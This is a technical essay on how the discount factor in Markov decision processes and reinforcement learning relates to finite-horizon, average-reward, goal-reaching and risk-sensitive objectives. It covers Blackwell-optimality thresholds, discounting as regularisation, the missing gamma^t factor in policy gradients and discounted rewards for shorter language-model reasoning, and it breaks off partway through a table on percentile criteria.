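The expansion also shows the effect of discounting when the agent may fail to reach the goal. With the goal indicator and γ close enough to 1, the optimal policy maximises the probability of success and, among policies that tie on that, minimises the average time on successful runs. This is Kolobov and colleagues' criterion with a cost of 1 per step. Trevizan and colleagues' version differs because it also counts failed runs. At γ = 0.99, the earlier plans X and Y have goal-indicator values of 0.591 and 0.582, and X still has the higher value as γ approaches 1.

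### How close to 1 is close enough

Suppose one option earns 10 per step, and another earns 11 per step but starts m steps later. The second has the higher discounted value when 11γᵐ > 10, or

γ > (10/11)^(1/m).

The threshold for γ is 0.909 for a delay of 1 step, about 0.999 for 100 steps and about 0.99999 for 10,000. At γ = 0.99, the option with the lower average reward is optimal under the discounted objective whenever the delay is 10 steps or more. A smaller advantage also raises the threshold. If the later option earned 10.01 instead of 11, a delay of 100 steps would require γ above 0.99999. Therefore, no single γ works for every problem.

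Testing a few values of γ can't show that one of them is high enough. Grand-Clément and Petrik prove that for any even number of values of γ between 0 and 1, there is a problem with two policies where the optimal policy changes at each of those values. An action could therefore be optimal at γ = 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 and still be wrong in the limit as γ approaches 1.

They also correct a common mistake about what Blackwell's theorem guarantees. Consider three options with these rewards:

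- 1 immediately
- 0, then 6, then −8
- 0, then 8/3, then −16/9

The first option is optimal for every γ from 1/2 upwards. But at γ = 3/4, the third has a discounted value of exactly 1 as well, so a program that solves the problem at 0.75 might return the third option, which isn't Blackwell-optimal. To be safe, γ must be above the point at which every discounted-optimal policy is Blackwell-optimal. They call this point the Blackwell discount factor, and here it is 3/4. (They add that the third option isn't average-optimal, but all three options have an average of 0.)

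Their main result is an upper limit on this factor for any finite problem whose probabilities and rewards are fractions with a common denominator m. If there are n states and no reward has a numerator above r in size, the Blackwell discount factor is less than 1 − η, where

η = 1 / [2 · N^(N/2 + 2) · (L + 1)^N], with N = 2n − 1 and L = 2n · r · m²ⁿ · 4ⁿ.

The proof expresses the crossing points as roots of a polynomial with integer coefficients, which also has a root at γ = 1. Different roots of such a polynomial must be at least some minimum distance apart, so the last crossing must be at least that far below 1.

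The guarantee is extremely conservative. In the maintenance problem, n = 2, m = 2 and r = 20, so η is about 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁵, even though any γ above 6/7 works. For an office robot with 20 states, where probabilities and rewards are multiples of 0.1 and no reward exceeds 10 in absolute value, the formula gives a discount factor with about 2,200 nines after the decimal point.

*Thresholds for sensitive optimality and Blackwell optimality in stochastic games* (2025) reduces the number of nines by a factor at least proportional to the number of states. It covers two-player turn-based games, which include ordinary MDPs as the one-player case. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest upper and lower bounds so far. It also gives the first bounds for Veinott's criteria in games with chance where a policy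 can have several recurrent classes.

Better proofs can't remove the difficulty entirely, because some small problems need a γ very close to 1. Suppose an agent can either earn 10 per step, or toss a fair coin each step, earning nothing until it gets 20 heads in a row and 11 per step after that. The 20 heads take about 2.1 million tosses on average, so γ must be above about 0.99999995 for the coin option to be optimal. Each extra head required adds only one state but roughly doubles the waiting time and the required effective horizon.

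A small loss in the average makes the requirement much milder. Suppose every reward is between 0 and 1, and the agent can get from any state to any other in at most H steps on average. The optimal discounted values of two states then differ by at most H. A policy's gain is 1 − γ times the average discounted value of the states it visits, as Naik and colleagues' derivation showed. The discounted-optimal policy therefore falls short of the best gain by at most (1 − γ)H. To lose no more than ε per step, it is enough to set

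γ = 1 − ε/H.

With H = 100 and ε = 0.01, this gives γ = 0.9999. *Thresholds for sensitive optimality and Blackwell optimality in stochastic games* attributes a result of this form to work from 2022.

### An exact conversion for some averages

Feinberg and Huang also convert some average-reward problems exactly into discounted ones, without moving γ towards 1. They require a state that the agent reaches within K steps on average from every state, including itself, under every stationary policy. The conversion again divides rewards by μ(s), now the longest expected time to reach that state from s, and adjusts the transition probabilities.

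In the maintenance problem, the worn state is such a state. The longest expected time to reach it is 2 steps for a new machine and 3 for a worn one, since a repaired machine has to wear out again. K is therefore 3, and the discount factor can be 2/3. In the converted problem, a new machine earns 10/2 = 5 and is still new at the next step with probability 0.75. Otherwise it moves to the extra state and earns nothing more. Its value is 5 / (1 − (2/3) × 0.75) = 10. For a worn machine, the value of repairing it is −5/3 + (2/3) × 10 = 5 and the value of running it forever is (4/3) / (1 − 2/3) = 4, which are the same as the two gains.

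With the original rewards and transitions, the optimal policy at a discount factor of 2/3 is never to repair. The conversion gives the right answer at 2/3 because it builds information about the longest delays into the new problem. The conversion doesn't apply to the three-branch example, where no state is common to every branch.

### Computation and data

Littman's remark about efficiency holds up well. *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems* (Littman, Dean and Kaelbling, 2013; originally 1995) gives a three-state example in which value iteration slows down sharply as γ approaches 1. The agent can incur a single cost of γ²/(1 − γ), or no cost now and a cost of 1 at every later step. The single cost is lower than the discounted total of the later ones, but value iteration starts from 0 and needs many passes to count enough of them. It selects the wrong action for about 22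 passes at γ = 0.9, 458 at γ = 0.99 and 6,900 at γ = 0.999.

Linear programming, which finds the values by optimising a sum subject to linear constraints, is less sensitive to γ because its running time depends on the number of digits in γ rather than on 1/(1 − γ). Grand-Clément and Petrik can therefore use it to find Blackwell-optimal policies in polynomial time, even though their discount factor is extremely close to 1. This result is mainly theoretical, since ordinary computer arithmetic stores about 16 digits and would round a discount factor with 2,200 nines to 1. If only the best average matters, a linear program can find it without a discount factor.

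Feinberg and Huang's conversions require us to find μ first, which means solving another goal problem to find the longest expected time. The conversion also doesn't speed up Howard's policy iteration, which evaluates a policy exactly and then improves it in every state, because the method goes through the same sequence of policies in the original and converted problems. But the conversion does provide a proof that, for a given number of states and actions, the number of iterations grows at most in proportion to K log K.

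Learning from data is harder, because the learner doesn't know how slow the environment is. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) studies objectives such as "eventually reach the goal", which succeed or fail on each run. In its example, there are two actions. Each time the learner tries the first, it reaches the goal with probability p, and each time it tries the second, it falls into a trap with probability p. Otherwise nothing happens. Repeating the first action eventually reaches the goal with probability 1, but the learner doesn't know which action is which.

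If p is one in a million, a learner that makes 100,000 attempts has only about a 10% chance of seeing either outcome. For any number of attempts fixed in advance, a small enough p means the learner will probably see neither. Yang and colleagues prove that a learner can have a general guarantee of near-optimal performance only for objectives it can settle within a fixed number of steps. They note a similar problem for long-run averages when nothing more is known about the environment.

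A discounted learner can have such a guarantee because discounting makes very slow successes almost worthless. At γ = 0.99, the right action in this example has a value of only about 0.0001, so a wrong guess loses almost no value. At γ = 0.9999999, the right action is worth about 0.91, and the guess matters again. A discounted objective can stand in for the objective of eventually succeeding only if γ is close enough to 1 for the environment, and the learner doesn't know how close that is.

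Some recent methods that use discounting to learn averages therefore assume a limit on how long the starting state affects the process. Others assume a limit such as H, which the learner uses to set γ. Halving the permitted loss ε then doubles the effective horizon, H/ε, over which the learner has to estimate values.

### Infinite and hidden states

Blackwell's proof requires finitely many policies, and without that condition a Blackwell-optimal policy may not exist. For example, suppose an agent on stair m of an endless staircase can either stay and earn 1 − 1/m or climb to the next stair and earn 0. With discount factor γ, climbing is worthwhile only when γ > 1 − 1/m². The agent climbs to stair 4 at γ = 0.9, where it earns 0.75 per step, and to stair 32 at γ = 0.999, where it earns about 0.97. The stopping point keeps moving up as γ approaches 1, so no policy is Blackwell-optimal.

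An agent that stays on each stair m for m steps before climbing still achieves the highest possible long-run average, which is 1. But for every γ, a discounted-optimal policy eventually stops climbing and has an average below 1. Littman's suggestion of moving γ close to 1 therefore fails here, although it can bring the discounted-optimal policy's average as close to 1 as we like.

Feinberg and Huang's conversions still work with infinitely many states if the same K applies everywhere and the costs and transitions meet some technical conditions. The staircase doesn't meet these conditions because an agent that keeps climbing never returns to any stair.

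Partial observability creates infinitely many states even in a small problem. An agent that can't see the state has to act on its belief, which gives a probability to each state it might be in. Littman treats these beliefs as the states of a new MDP. If there are two hidden states, the new MDP has one state for each probability, from 0 to 1, of being in the first. The finite-horizon conversion still works, but Blackwell's proof no longer applies because it requires finitely many states.

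We can approximate a discounted value over beliefs as closely as we like by ignoring rewards after a late enough step. Latha and colleagues found that no algorithm can decide in every case whether an agent that sees only part of the state can guarantee a given long-run average. A general method for choosing γ in such problems therefore looks unlikely.

### Worst cases and other agents

None of these conversions changes how the objective combines different sequences. Each converts one expectation into another, while Littman's scheme also includes objectives that use the worst case. If outcomes are ranked by their worst case, a certain 10 beats a certain 1, but a certain 1 beats any lottery between 10 and 0 that has a chance of 0, however small.

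To express these preferences as expected values, we would need numbers u(0), u(1) and u(10) such that u(1) > p·u(0) + (1 − p)·u(10) for every positive probability p. As p approaches 0, this requires u(1) to be at least u(10), which contradicts the preference for 10 over 1. So no fixed set of rewards can express the worst case for all lotteries, however many states we add. Opponents are a separate difficulty, because a single-agent MDP has no second player choosing actions to reduce the value.

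A larger state does help with some other summaries. To maximise the probability that the total over k steps exceeds 20, we can include the running total and the time in the state and give a single reward of 1 at the end if the total is above 20. The objective is then an ordinary expected sum over a finite horizon, which we can convert to a discounted one.

### How much of the claim holds

| Original objective | Discount factor | Result |
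| --- | --- | --- |
| Sum over k steps | any γ above 0 | exact, with k copies of each state and rescaled rewards |
| Total cost until the goal, if every policy arrives within K steps on average | at least (K − 1)/K | exact, with rescaled costs and new transition probabilities |
| Long-run average, if every policy reaches a common state within K steps on average | at least (K − 1)/K | exact, with rescaled rewards and new transition probabilities |
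| Long-run average in any other finite MDP | above a threshold that depends on the problem | optimal policies agree, but no single γ works for all problems |
| Long-run average with infinitely many states | none in some problems | can fail for every γ |
| Worst case | none that works for all lotteries | no general conversion |

Littman's claim therefore holds for finite horizons and for averages in finite, fully observable MDPs, if we can choose γ after seeing the problem, but it is false for his scheme as a whole. Bowling and colleagues' varying discount factor covers episodes and undiscounted sums more directly, but γ is then no longer a constant below 1, as it is in Littman's scheme.

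## Whether the discount factor states a preference or tunes an algorithm

Moving γ close enough to 1 to recover a long-run average means choosing γ to suit the problem, which an investor who discounts at the interest rate cannot do. Much of the disagreement about whether γ can be adjusted disappears once we separate two uses of it. The judging γ is part of the objective and determines which of two policies is better. The training γ is the one an algorithm uses to compute or learn a policy. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, call these the evaluation and guidance discount factors, and show that the best training γ can be well below the judging γ.

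### The case for each position

If γ reflects interest, a risk of death or the axioms of Koopmans and Pitis, it is part of the problem's definition. Changing it changes the ranking of policies, so lowering γ to get better results may only change what counts as better. In the three-branch example, a planner that uses γ = 0.9 picks the second branch, which is a mistake if policies are judged with γ = 0.95, because the third branch is then preferred. Comparing discounted scores can't show which γ is better, because raising γ increases the value of a steady positive reward even if the policy stays the same.

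The opposing case, that the discount factor γ tunes an algorithm, starts from what practitioners do. Pitis concedes that the motive for discounting in machine learning has historically been practical. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style account, presents γ both as a weight on future rewards and as a mathematical convenience. *XQCfD* (2026), which speeds up learning with earlier data and policies, sets γ by a formula that uses the length of the episode and no measure of time preference. For episodes of T steps, the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) is T/5, with γ kept between 0.95 and 0.995. A 500-step episode therefore gets γ = 0.99.

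A discount factor can still be set wrongly. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026) describes an agent on a line of six positions whose optimal policy under discounting can miss a goal that the agent could reach, even though the example involves no chance and no missing data. The paper states that a careful choice of γ could prevent this, but calls discounting a heuristic.

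### Planning from limited data

Jiang and colleagues study a planner that estimates a model from data and then acts as if the model were correct. They fix the γ used to judge the policy and vary only the γ used in training. If the model were perfect, the only reason to lower the training γ would be to save computing time, but when the model is estimated, a lower γ can also keep the policy from overfitting to chance features of the data.

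Their explanation is that fewer policies could be optimal at a lower γ. Suppose the rewards are known and the transition probabilities could be anything. At γ = 0, only the policy with the highest immediate reward in each state can be optimal (if there are no ties). As γ rises, other policies join the set and none drops out. For example, suppose a policy is optimal at γ = 0.5. If the model is changed so that the agent stays where it is with probability 8/9 at each step and otherwise moves as before, then every policy's value at γ = 0.9 is exactly five times its value at γ = 0.5 in the original model, so the same policy is still optimal.

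The maintenance problem, where the agent can repair a worn machine or keep running it, shows the effect. Suppose the planner knows everything except the probability that a new machine wears out in a given step. At a training γ below 0.6, no estimate of that probability can make repairing optimal, so errors in the estimate do not change the planner's policy. At a training γ of 0.8, the planner repairs if its estimate is below about 0.42. The table gives the average loss for a worn machine, evaluated at γ = 0.8, when the planner uses the observed frequency of wear as its estimate.

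| True chance of wear | Training γ | Loss after 2 observations | Loss after 100 observations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.54 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 10.6 | 10.6 |

When the true chance is 0.5, never repairing is right. The planner with the lower γ never repairs, while the other repairs by mistake a quarter of the time, whenever both observations happen to show no wear. The lower γ therefore prevents an error due to chance. When the true chance is 0.1, repairing is right, but the planner with the lower γ still never repairs, and more data can't correct this error.

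Jiang and colleagues prove a bound on the loss that has the same two parts. With rewards between 0 and R, a judging factor γₑ and n observations of each action in each state, the loss is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

R(γₑ − γ) / [(1 − γₑ)(1 − γ)] + [2R / (1 − γ)²] · √( ln(2·S·A·Π / δ) / 2n ),

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and Π is the number of policies that could be optimal at γ. The first part falls as γ rises. The second rises with γ but shrinks as data accumulate.

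They tested the prediction on 1,000 random MDPs with 10 states and 2 actions. For each MDP, they generated 1,000 datasets at each of four sizes, from 5 to 50 ten-step sequences. They planned from each dataset with training discount factors from 0 to 0.99, and evaluated each policy in the true MDP at γ = 0.99. In the MDP they plot, the loss was lowest at an intermediate training factor, which rose with the amount of data. On average, the best training factor was between 0.4 and 0.65, and it correlated positively with the amount of data in almost every MDP.

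Those averages probably exaggerate how low γ should be. Several values of γ often produce the same policy, and Jiang and colleagues broke such ties at random, which would put the average below 0.99 even with a perfect model. The losses are better evidence. No single training γ was best at every sample size. A planner that chose γ by cross-validation, which tests each candidate on data not used to estimate the model, came close to the best fixed γ at each size without knowing the true model.

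The same pattern appeared in a task where a planner had an accurate simulator but was limited in how many simulations it could run. An intermediate planning depth gave the highest reward, and the best depth increased as the number of simulations rose from 5,000 to 100,000.

### Discounting as regularisation

Regularisation is the general name for methods that restrain a learner so that it doesn't overfit. A common kind, L2 regularisation, penalises large parameters. Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, show that lowering γ is equivalent to adding a penalty of a similar kind. They study temporal-difference learning, which repeatedly moves the estimated value V(s) towards r + γV(s′). Using a training factor γ gives exactly the same sequence of estimates as using the judging factor γₑ with three changes:

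- multiply every reward by γₑ/γ
- add a penalty of λV(s)², where λ = (γₑ − γ)/(2γ)
- multiply the learning rate by γ/γₑ

For γₑ = 0.99 and γ = 0.9, the modified learner multiplies rewards by 1.1 and uses λ = 0.05. A state that earns 1 at every step forever has a value of 10 at γ = 0.9. The modified learner settles where 1.1 + 0.99V − V − 0.1V = 0, which also gives V = 10.

In experiments on random 4 × 4 grids evaluated at γ = 0.99, a lower γ improved this learner's estimates when data were scarce. It helped more when the data covered the states evenly and when the process moved slowly between regions. L2 regularisation, a penalty unrelated to time, did about as well with γ left at 0.99. This is good evidence that lowering γ in these tasks tunes the algorithm rather than expressing a preference about time.

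They also trained simulated robots with the deep-learning method TD3, using at most 200,000 steps of experience, and judged the results by undiscounted reward (γ = 1). The best training γ was around 0.99 with 200,000 steps and generally lower with less data. L2 regularisation was sometimes better and sometimes worse than a lower γ, so the two are not always interchangeable.

A later paper, *On the Role of Discount Factor in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022), confirms the trade-off for learners that have only a fixed dataset. It proves a similar bound, and the best γ for training is again no higher than the γ used to judge the policy. It also shows that a lower γ can act as pessimism. If no reward is negative, planning with γ = 0.9 instead of 0.99 is like assuming a 9% chance at every step of falling into a state that earns nothing more.

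Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Discount Regularization*, identify a flaw in using a lower γ for regularisation. A lower γ acts like a prior, a set of imaginary observations added to the real ones, but the prior is stronger where there are more real data. A formula in *Comparison and Unification of Three Regularization Methods in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) implies that lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.9 has the same effect on the best policy as adding imaginary observations equal to 10% of the real ones, spread evenly over all next states. An action with 10 observations gets 1 imaginary observation, while one with 1,000 gets 100, although the second needs less correction. Rathnam and colleagues found that a lower γ performs poorly when data are uneven, and propose setting the amount of regularisation separately for each state and action.

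The original loss bound is also very loose. With rewards up to 1, a judging γ of 0.99 and a training γ of 0.5, its first part alone is 98, although no policy can lose more than 100. In *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, Lefebvre and Durand (2025) give a bound that is tighter in most of the random problems they tried. It builds on *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, in which Jiang, Singh and Tewari measure features such as how much actions affect the next state. If actions don't affect it, training with γ = 0 loses nothing at any judging γ. Lefebvre and Durand also argue that a short horizon can be more suitable when the agent sees only part of the state, because hidden information reduces its control over what happens next. This depends on the agent still being able to act well with what it sees.

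The best training γ also depends on the algorithm. As we saw earlier, subtracting the average reward removed some of the harm from a γ near 1 without changing the task. *AdaGamma* (2026) lets γ vary by state. Pitis also derived a discount factor that varies by state, but from an agent's preferences, so a factor of this form can either state a preference or tune an algorithm.

### A missing factor in policy-gradient methods

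In many learning programs, the discount factor doesn't consistently define any objective. A policy-gradient method stores a policy as adjustable parameters and tries to move them in the direction that raises the objective fastest, called the gradient. For a discounted sum, the gradient is

E[ Σ γᵗ · ψ(sₜ, aₜ) · Q(sₜ, aₜ) ],

where ψ is the direction that makes action aₜ more likely and Q is the discounted value of taking it. Q discounts rewards back to step t, and γᵗ discounts them the rest of the way to the start.

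Most implementations keep the discount inside Q but drop the factor γᵗ. At γ = 0.99, that factor would reduce the weight of a decision at step 500 to 0.7%, so the program would learn very little from the later part of an episode. *A Coupled Flow Approach to Imitation Learning* (2023) gives stability and lower variance as the reasons for leaving it out.

Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, prove that the resulting update need not be the gradient of any objective. In their example, the agent must choose correctly twice to earn a reward of 1. It chooses correctly with probability p at the first decision and q at the second. The discounted objective is γpq, so γ multiplies both the p and q components of its gradient, and neither component of the undiscounted gradient. In the resulting update, γ multiplies only the p component, because the first decision is one step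 away from the reward and the second earns it immediately.

When γ < 1, this update is not the gradient of any function. If it were, its integral around any closed loop would be zero. Consider a loop that raises p from 0.2 to 0.8, then raises q from 0.2 to 0.8, then returns p to 0.2, and finally returns q to 0.2. The integral around this loop is 0.36(1 − γ), which is 0.036 at γ = 0.9.

They also show that the update can lead to the worst possible policy. The agent makes two decisions, and a single parameter controls both, so it has the same probability of choosing "left" each time. The rewards are:

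| Decision | Left | Right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | +1 | −1 |
| Second | −2, then +100 | +2, then −100 |

Always choosing left earns 99 in total, and always choosing right earns −99. Left is also better with γ = 0, because only the first reward counts. But the common update uses the immediate rewards at both decisions and gives both full weight. Going right earns 4 more than going left at the second decision and only 2 less at the first, so the agent learns to go right. Restoring γᵗ would remove the second decision from the update and fix the problem. Nota and Thomas say that similar examples exist for γ = 0.99 with longer episodes.

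The proof covers updates summed over whole episodes, with exact values and data from the current policy, so it doesn't directly apply to programs that reuse old data or add other terms. All eight algorithms that Nota and Thomas reviewed omit the factor, but only one of the eight papers acknowledges the omission. Nota and Thomas also note that such methods work well in practice, and that the reason is still an open question.

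*A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Zhang, Laroche and colleagues, 2020) considers two interpretations of the missing γᵗ. If the true objective is undiscounted, γᵗ should be absent, and discounting the values is a compromise that makes them easier to learn. If the true objective is discounted, omitting γᵗ gives late decisions extra weight, which acts as an additional training task. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) takes the first view and treats the update as a biased approximation to the undiscounted gradient. *Analysis of On-policy Policy Gradient Methods under the Distribution Mismatch* (2025) reviews several corrections, including restoring γᵗ, and studies what guarantees remain without them.

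The first interpretation fits the usual practice better, because these programs are often judged by undiscounted reward, and in such programs γ is a setting of the algorithm. A γ used to judge policies is still meaningful for someone whose objective really is discounted, but entering it into standard software won't necessarily optimise that objective.

### Shorter reasoning in language models

A language model that works through a maths problem produces a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. We can treat each token as an action and give a reward of 1 at the end if the answer is correct. With γ = 1, the expected total reward is the model's accuracy, and the length of the reasoning doesn't affect the reward.

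*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues, 2025) instead multiplies the reward for a correct answer by γᴷ, where K is the number of reasoning tokens. This is the discounted goal indicator, so a γ close enough to 1 makes accuracy the first priority and shorter correct responses the second. The paper leaves a separate reward for correct formatting undiscounted. Discounting the whole response reduced accuracy by about 0.5 to 1 percentage point on a set of school maths problems, because the model sometimes dropped required tags or digits.

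They compared training with and without discounting on four models. The table shows three of them.

| Model | Test | Accuracy, γ = 1 | Accuracy, γ < 1 | Tokens, γ = 1 | Tokens, γ < 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K | 91.06% | 91.07% | 218 | 170 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MATH | 64.80% | 64.55% | 491 | 385 |
| Llama 3 8B | GSM8K | 80.87% | 81.07% | 125 | 109 |
| Llama 3 8B | MATH | 24.48% | 24.75% | 328 | 258 |
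| Phi-4 | AIME 2025 | 14.00% | 19.33% | 1,264 | 800 |
| Phi-4 | Minerva | 28.46% | 29.85% | 554 | 318 |
| Phi-4 | Olympiad | 36.91% | 35.67% | 1,060 | 708 |

Responses became 13% to 43% shorter in these tests. Accuracy changed little on the first two, which have the most repeated runs. The apparent gain on AIME amounts to less than two of its 30 problems. Responses from the fourth model, Qwen2.5 14B, became 14% to 22% shorter.

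The researchers chose the γ that gave the shortest responses among the values that matched the undiscounted model's accuracy in training. The experiment therefore shows that some γ below 1 can save tokens with little or no loss of accuracy, not that discounting in general does. When they varied γ with a smaller model, low values shortened responses further but could reduce accuracy. They also adjusted the number of training responses so that the discounted models weren't trained on much less text than the undiscounted one.

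Here γ both states a preference and tunes an algorithm. The wish for shorter answers is a preference, and the objective omits it when γ = 1. Below 1, γ determines how much accuracy a shorter answer is worth. At γ = 0.999, cutting a correct response from 200 reasoning tokens to 150 makes up for a relative loss of accuracy of up to 4.9%, and at γ = 0.9999, up to 0.5%. But Ayoub and colleagues chose γ by tuning, with accuracy as the standard, rather than by deciding what this trade-off should be.

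They also suggest that a small penalty per token gives the same ordering, accuracy first and then length. But if the penalty applies to every response, the two rules can rank equally accurate models differently, as with the earlier plans X and Y. Discounting reduces the reward only for correct answers, so it doesn't discourage long wrong answers, while the penalty does.

### A test that separates the two uses

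To find out what γ does in a given application, we can fix the objective used to judge policies and vary the training γ and the amount of data independently. We should run each combination many times and score every policy in the true environment or on a large separate dataset. Jiang and colleagues warn that scoring policies with a model built from a small validation set can bias the results toward short-sighted ones.

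If the training γ only expresses the judge's preference, the judging γ should be among the best training values at every sample size. If the training γ also controls overfitting, lower values should perform better when data are scarce, and this advantage should disappear as data accumulate. Because several values can tie for best, it is better to compare whole loss curves than the single best γ. We should also tune the learning rate and other regularisation separately for each γ. Otherwise, a lower γ might perform better only because it adds a penalty that the learner lacked, as the equivalence found by Amit and colleagues shows.

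Jiang and colleagues ran experiments with this design, and their results favour the second prediction, but only for random problems with ten states. The robot experiments are larger but stop at 200,000 steps, so they can't show whether the best γ keeps rising towards the judging γ.

A second comparison keeps data plentiful and changes the discount factor used to evaluate policies. In the three-branch example, the third branch is best when evaluated with γ = 0.95, and the second is best with γ = 0.8. No single training γ suits both evaluations, and extra data doesn't help. The two evaluations need different training values only because they reflect different preferences.

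For language models, we could score performance as accuracy minus a stated penalty per token, then train with several values of γ on, say, 1,000 and 10,000 problems. If the best γ changed with the penalty but not with the number of problems, it would reflect the penalty. If it changed with the number of problems, it would also be tuning the learning algorithm.

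## Whether an expected sum is enough: worst cases, risk and other agents

Nearly all the objectives so far, discounted or not, take an expectation over the sequences that a policy might produce. Suppose an agent can choose between a certain reward of 10 and a fair coin toss that gives 0 or 30. The table shows the value of each option under seven criteria, where v is the total reward. The last column shows whether a planner can work backwards using one number per state or must also keep track of the rewards already received.

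| Criterion | Definition | Certain 10 | 0 or 30 | One-step recursion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expectation | average of v | 10 | **15** | yes |
| Worst case | smallest possible v | **10** | 0 | yes |
| Best case | largest possible v | 10 | **30** | yes |
| Exponential, λ = −0.1 | (1/λ) log E[exp(λv)] | **10** | 6.4 | yes, without discounting |
| 30th percentile | smallest x with Pr(v ≤ x) ≥ 0.3 | **10** | 0 | no |
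| Conditional value at risk, 50% | average of the worst half of outcomes | **10** | 0 | no |
| Target of 20 | Pr(v ≥ 20) | 0 | **0.5** | no |

### The case for the expectation

The most practical argument for using the expectation is that choices are often repeated. Over 100 independent choices, always gambling earns 1,500 on average, and the chance that it earns less than the 1,000 from always taking the certain reward is below 1 in 2,000. The expectation is also easy to compute, because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations.

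Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms support it too, but they only require the agent to maximise the expectation of some utility. If 0, 10 and 30 are already utilities, refusing the gamble is a mistake, because the numbers already reflect any dislike of risk. If they are pounds or minutes, the agent can consistently refuse the gamble.

Koenig, Muise and Sanner argue in *Non-Traditional Objective Functions for MDPs* that planning research relies too much on reaching a goal at the lowest expected cost. Operations researchers studied many objectives for MDPs, but artificial intelligence researchers mostly kept the simplest one and worked on solving larger problems. Many of the intended applications, such as handling oil spills and operating spacecraft, involve high stakes and a single attempt, so a good average over many repetitions can't justify the choice of expected cost. Similarly, a contestant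 on *Who Wants to Be a Millionaire* may sensibly stop before the last question even if continuing has the higher expected prize.

Replacing each reward with its utility usually doesn't work. With a square-root utility, a single reward of 10 has a utility of 3.16, while two rewards of 5 have a utility of 2.24 each, or 4.47 together, so the agent would pay to receive the same money in instalments. The utility has to apply to the total, which makes most risk-sensitive objectives hard to compute.

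### Worst cases and best cases

Worst-case planning keeps a simple recursion. It replaces the average over next states with a minimum over the next states that are possible:

V(s) = maxₐ min [ R(s, a) + γV(s′) ], where the minimum covers every s′ with P(s′ | s, a) > 0.

Heger (1994), in *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, gave algorithms for this criterion, including a counterpart to Q-learning called Q̂-learning. Tosatto (2018), in *Risk Aware RL*, writes its update as

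Q(s, a) ← min { Q(s, a), r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) }.

If the estimates start high enough, each one falls to the worst result seen so far and never rises. The learner doesn't need to estimate any probabilities. But one faulty sensor reading can lower an estimate permanently, and the learner cannot allow for a disaster it has never observed.

The criterion's main weakness is that it ignores how unlikely the worst case is. Suppose a step costs 1 and reaches the goal 99% of the time, but otherwise leaves the agent where it was. Its expected total cost is 1.01. In the worst case it fails forever, and the total cost without discounting is infinite. Even with discounting, failing forever costs more than any detour that always works, so a worst-case planner prefers such a detour even if it takes a million steps. If every move can fail, as with the mail robot, all policies have the same worst case and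 the criterion doesn't distinguish between them. Planning for the best case has the opposite fault, because it treats a step that works 1% of the time as if it always worked.

*Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* calls the worst-case criterion typically too restrictive. Latha and colleagues use a milder version, which takes an expectation but assumes the worst about unknown probabilities. If the step's chance of success is between 95% and 99%, its highest expected cost is 1/0.95, or about 1.05. *Robust, Risk-Sensitive, and Data-driven Control of Markov Decision Processes* shows that this kind of planning is equivalent to a game against nature if the uncertainty is "rectangular", meaning that nature can choose each state's probabilities separately. Koenig and colleagues also describe work that limits how hostile nature can be. For example, if we allow at most two failures, the 99% step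 costs at most 3.

### Exponential utility

Ronald Howard and James Matheson published a recursion in 1972 for the exponential criterion (1/λ) log E[exp(λv)]. With t steps left and no discounting, it is

Vₜ(s) = maxₐ { R(s, a) + (1/λ) log Σ P(s′ | s, a) · exp(λVₜ₋₁(s′)) }.

The recursion works because exp(λ(x + y)) = exp(λx) · exp(λy). Rewards already received multiply the utility of every continuation by the same factor, so they can't change which continuation is best.

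The agent is risk-averse when λ is negative and risk-seeking when λ is positive. The criterion approaches the expectation as λ goes to 0, the worst case as λ goes to −∞, and the best case as λ goes to +∞. In the coin example, the agent takes the gamble if λ is above about −0.048. If the total is normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², the criterion equals μ + λσ²/2.

Exponential utility has implausible consequences. At λ = −0.1, an even chance of 0 or any prize, however large, is worth at most 10 · log 2, or 6.9, so the agent would choose a certain 10 over a coin toss for a billion. Repeating a gamble doesn't change the agent's preference, because the values of independent gambles add. The agent values 100 of the original gambles at 645 and still prefers the certain 1,000. Koenig and colleagues object that people usually become less risk-averse as they get richer, whereas this agent's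 attitude to a gamble never depends on its wealth.

Discounting complicates the recursion because it shrinks later rewards. At step t, a planner must use λγᵗ in place of λ, so the policy depends on t. With λ = −0.1 and γ = 0.9, an agent offered our choice takes the certain 10 at step 6 but the gamble at step 7.

*Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* also criticizes exponential objectives because there is no obvious way to learn them without a model. *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* (Marthe, Garivier and Vernade, 2023) describes a later solution by Vivek Borkar. His version of Q-learning averages exp(λQ) instead of Q, then converts the result back with a logarithm.

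### Percentiles and conditional value at risk

A percentile criterion is easy to explain to someone who wants to be reasonably sure of a particular result, but it doesn't account for how bad the outcomes below the chosen percentile are. Suppose a policy earns 11 with probability 95% and loses 1,000 otherwise. Its 10th percentile is 11, so it ranks above a guaranteed 10. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) avoids this by averaging all the outcomes in the worst part of the distribution. For this policy, the average of the worst 10% is −494.5.

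Neither criterion has a one-step recursion. An earlier coin toss added to our example shows why. Heads gives 40 and ends the process, while tails leads to the choice between the certain 10 and the gamble.

| Plan if the coin lands tails | Possible totals | 30th percentile | CVaR, 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
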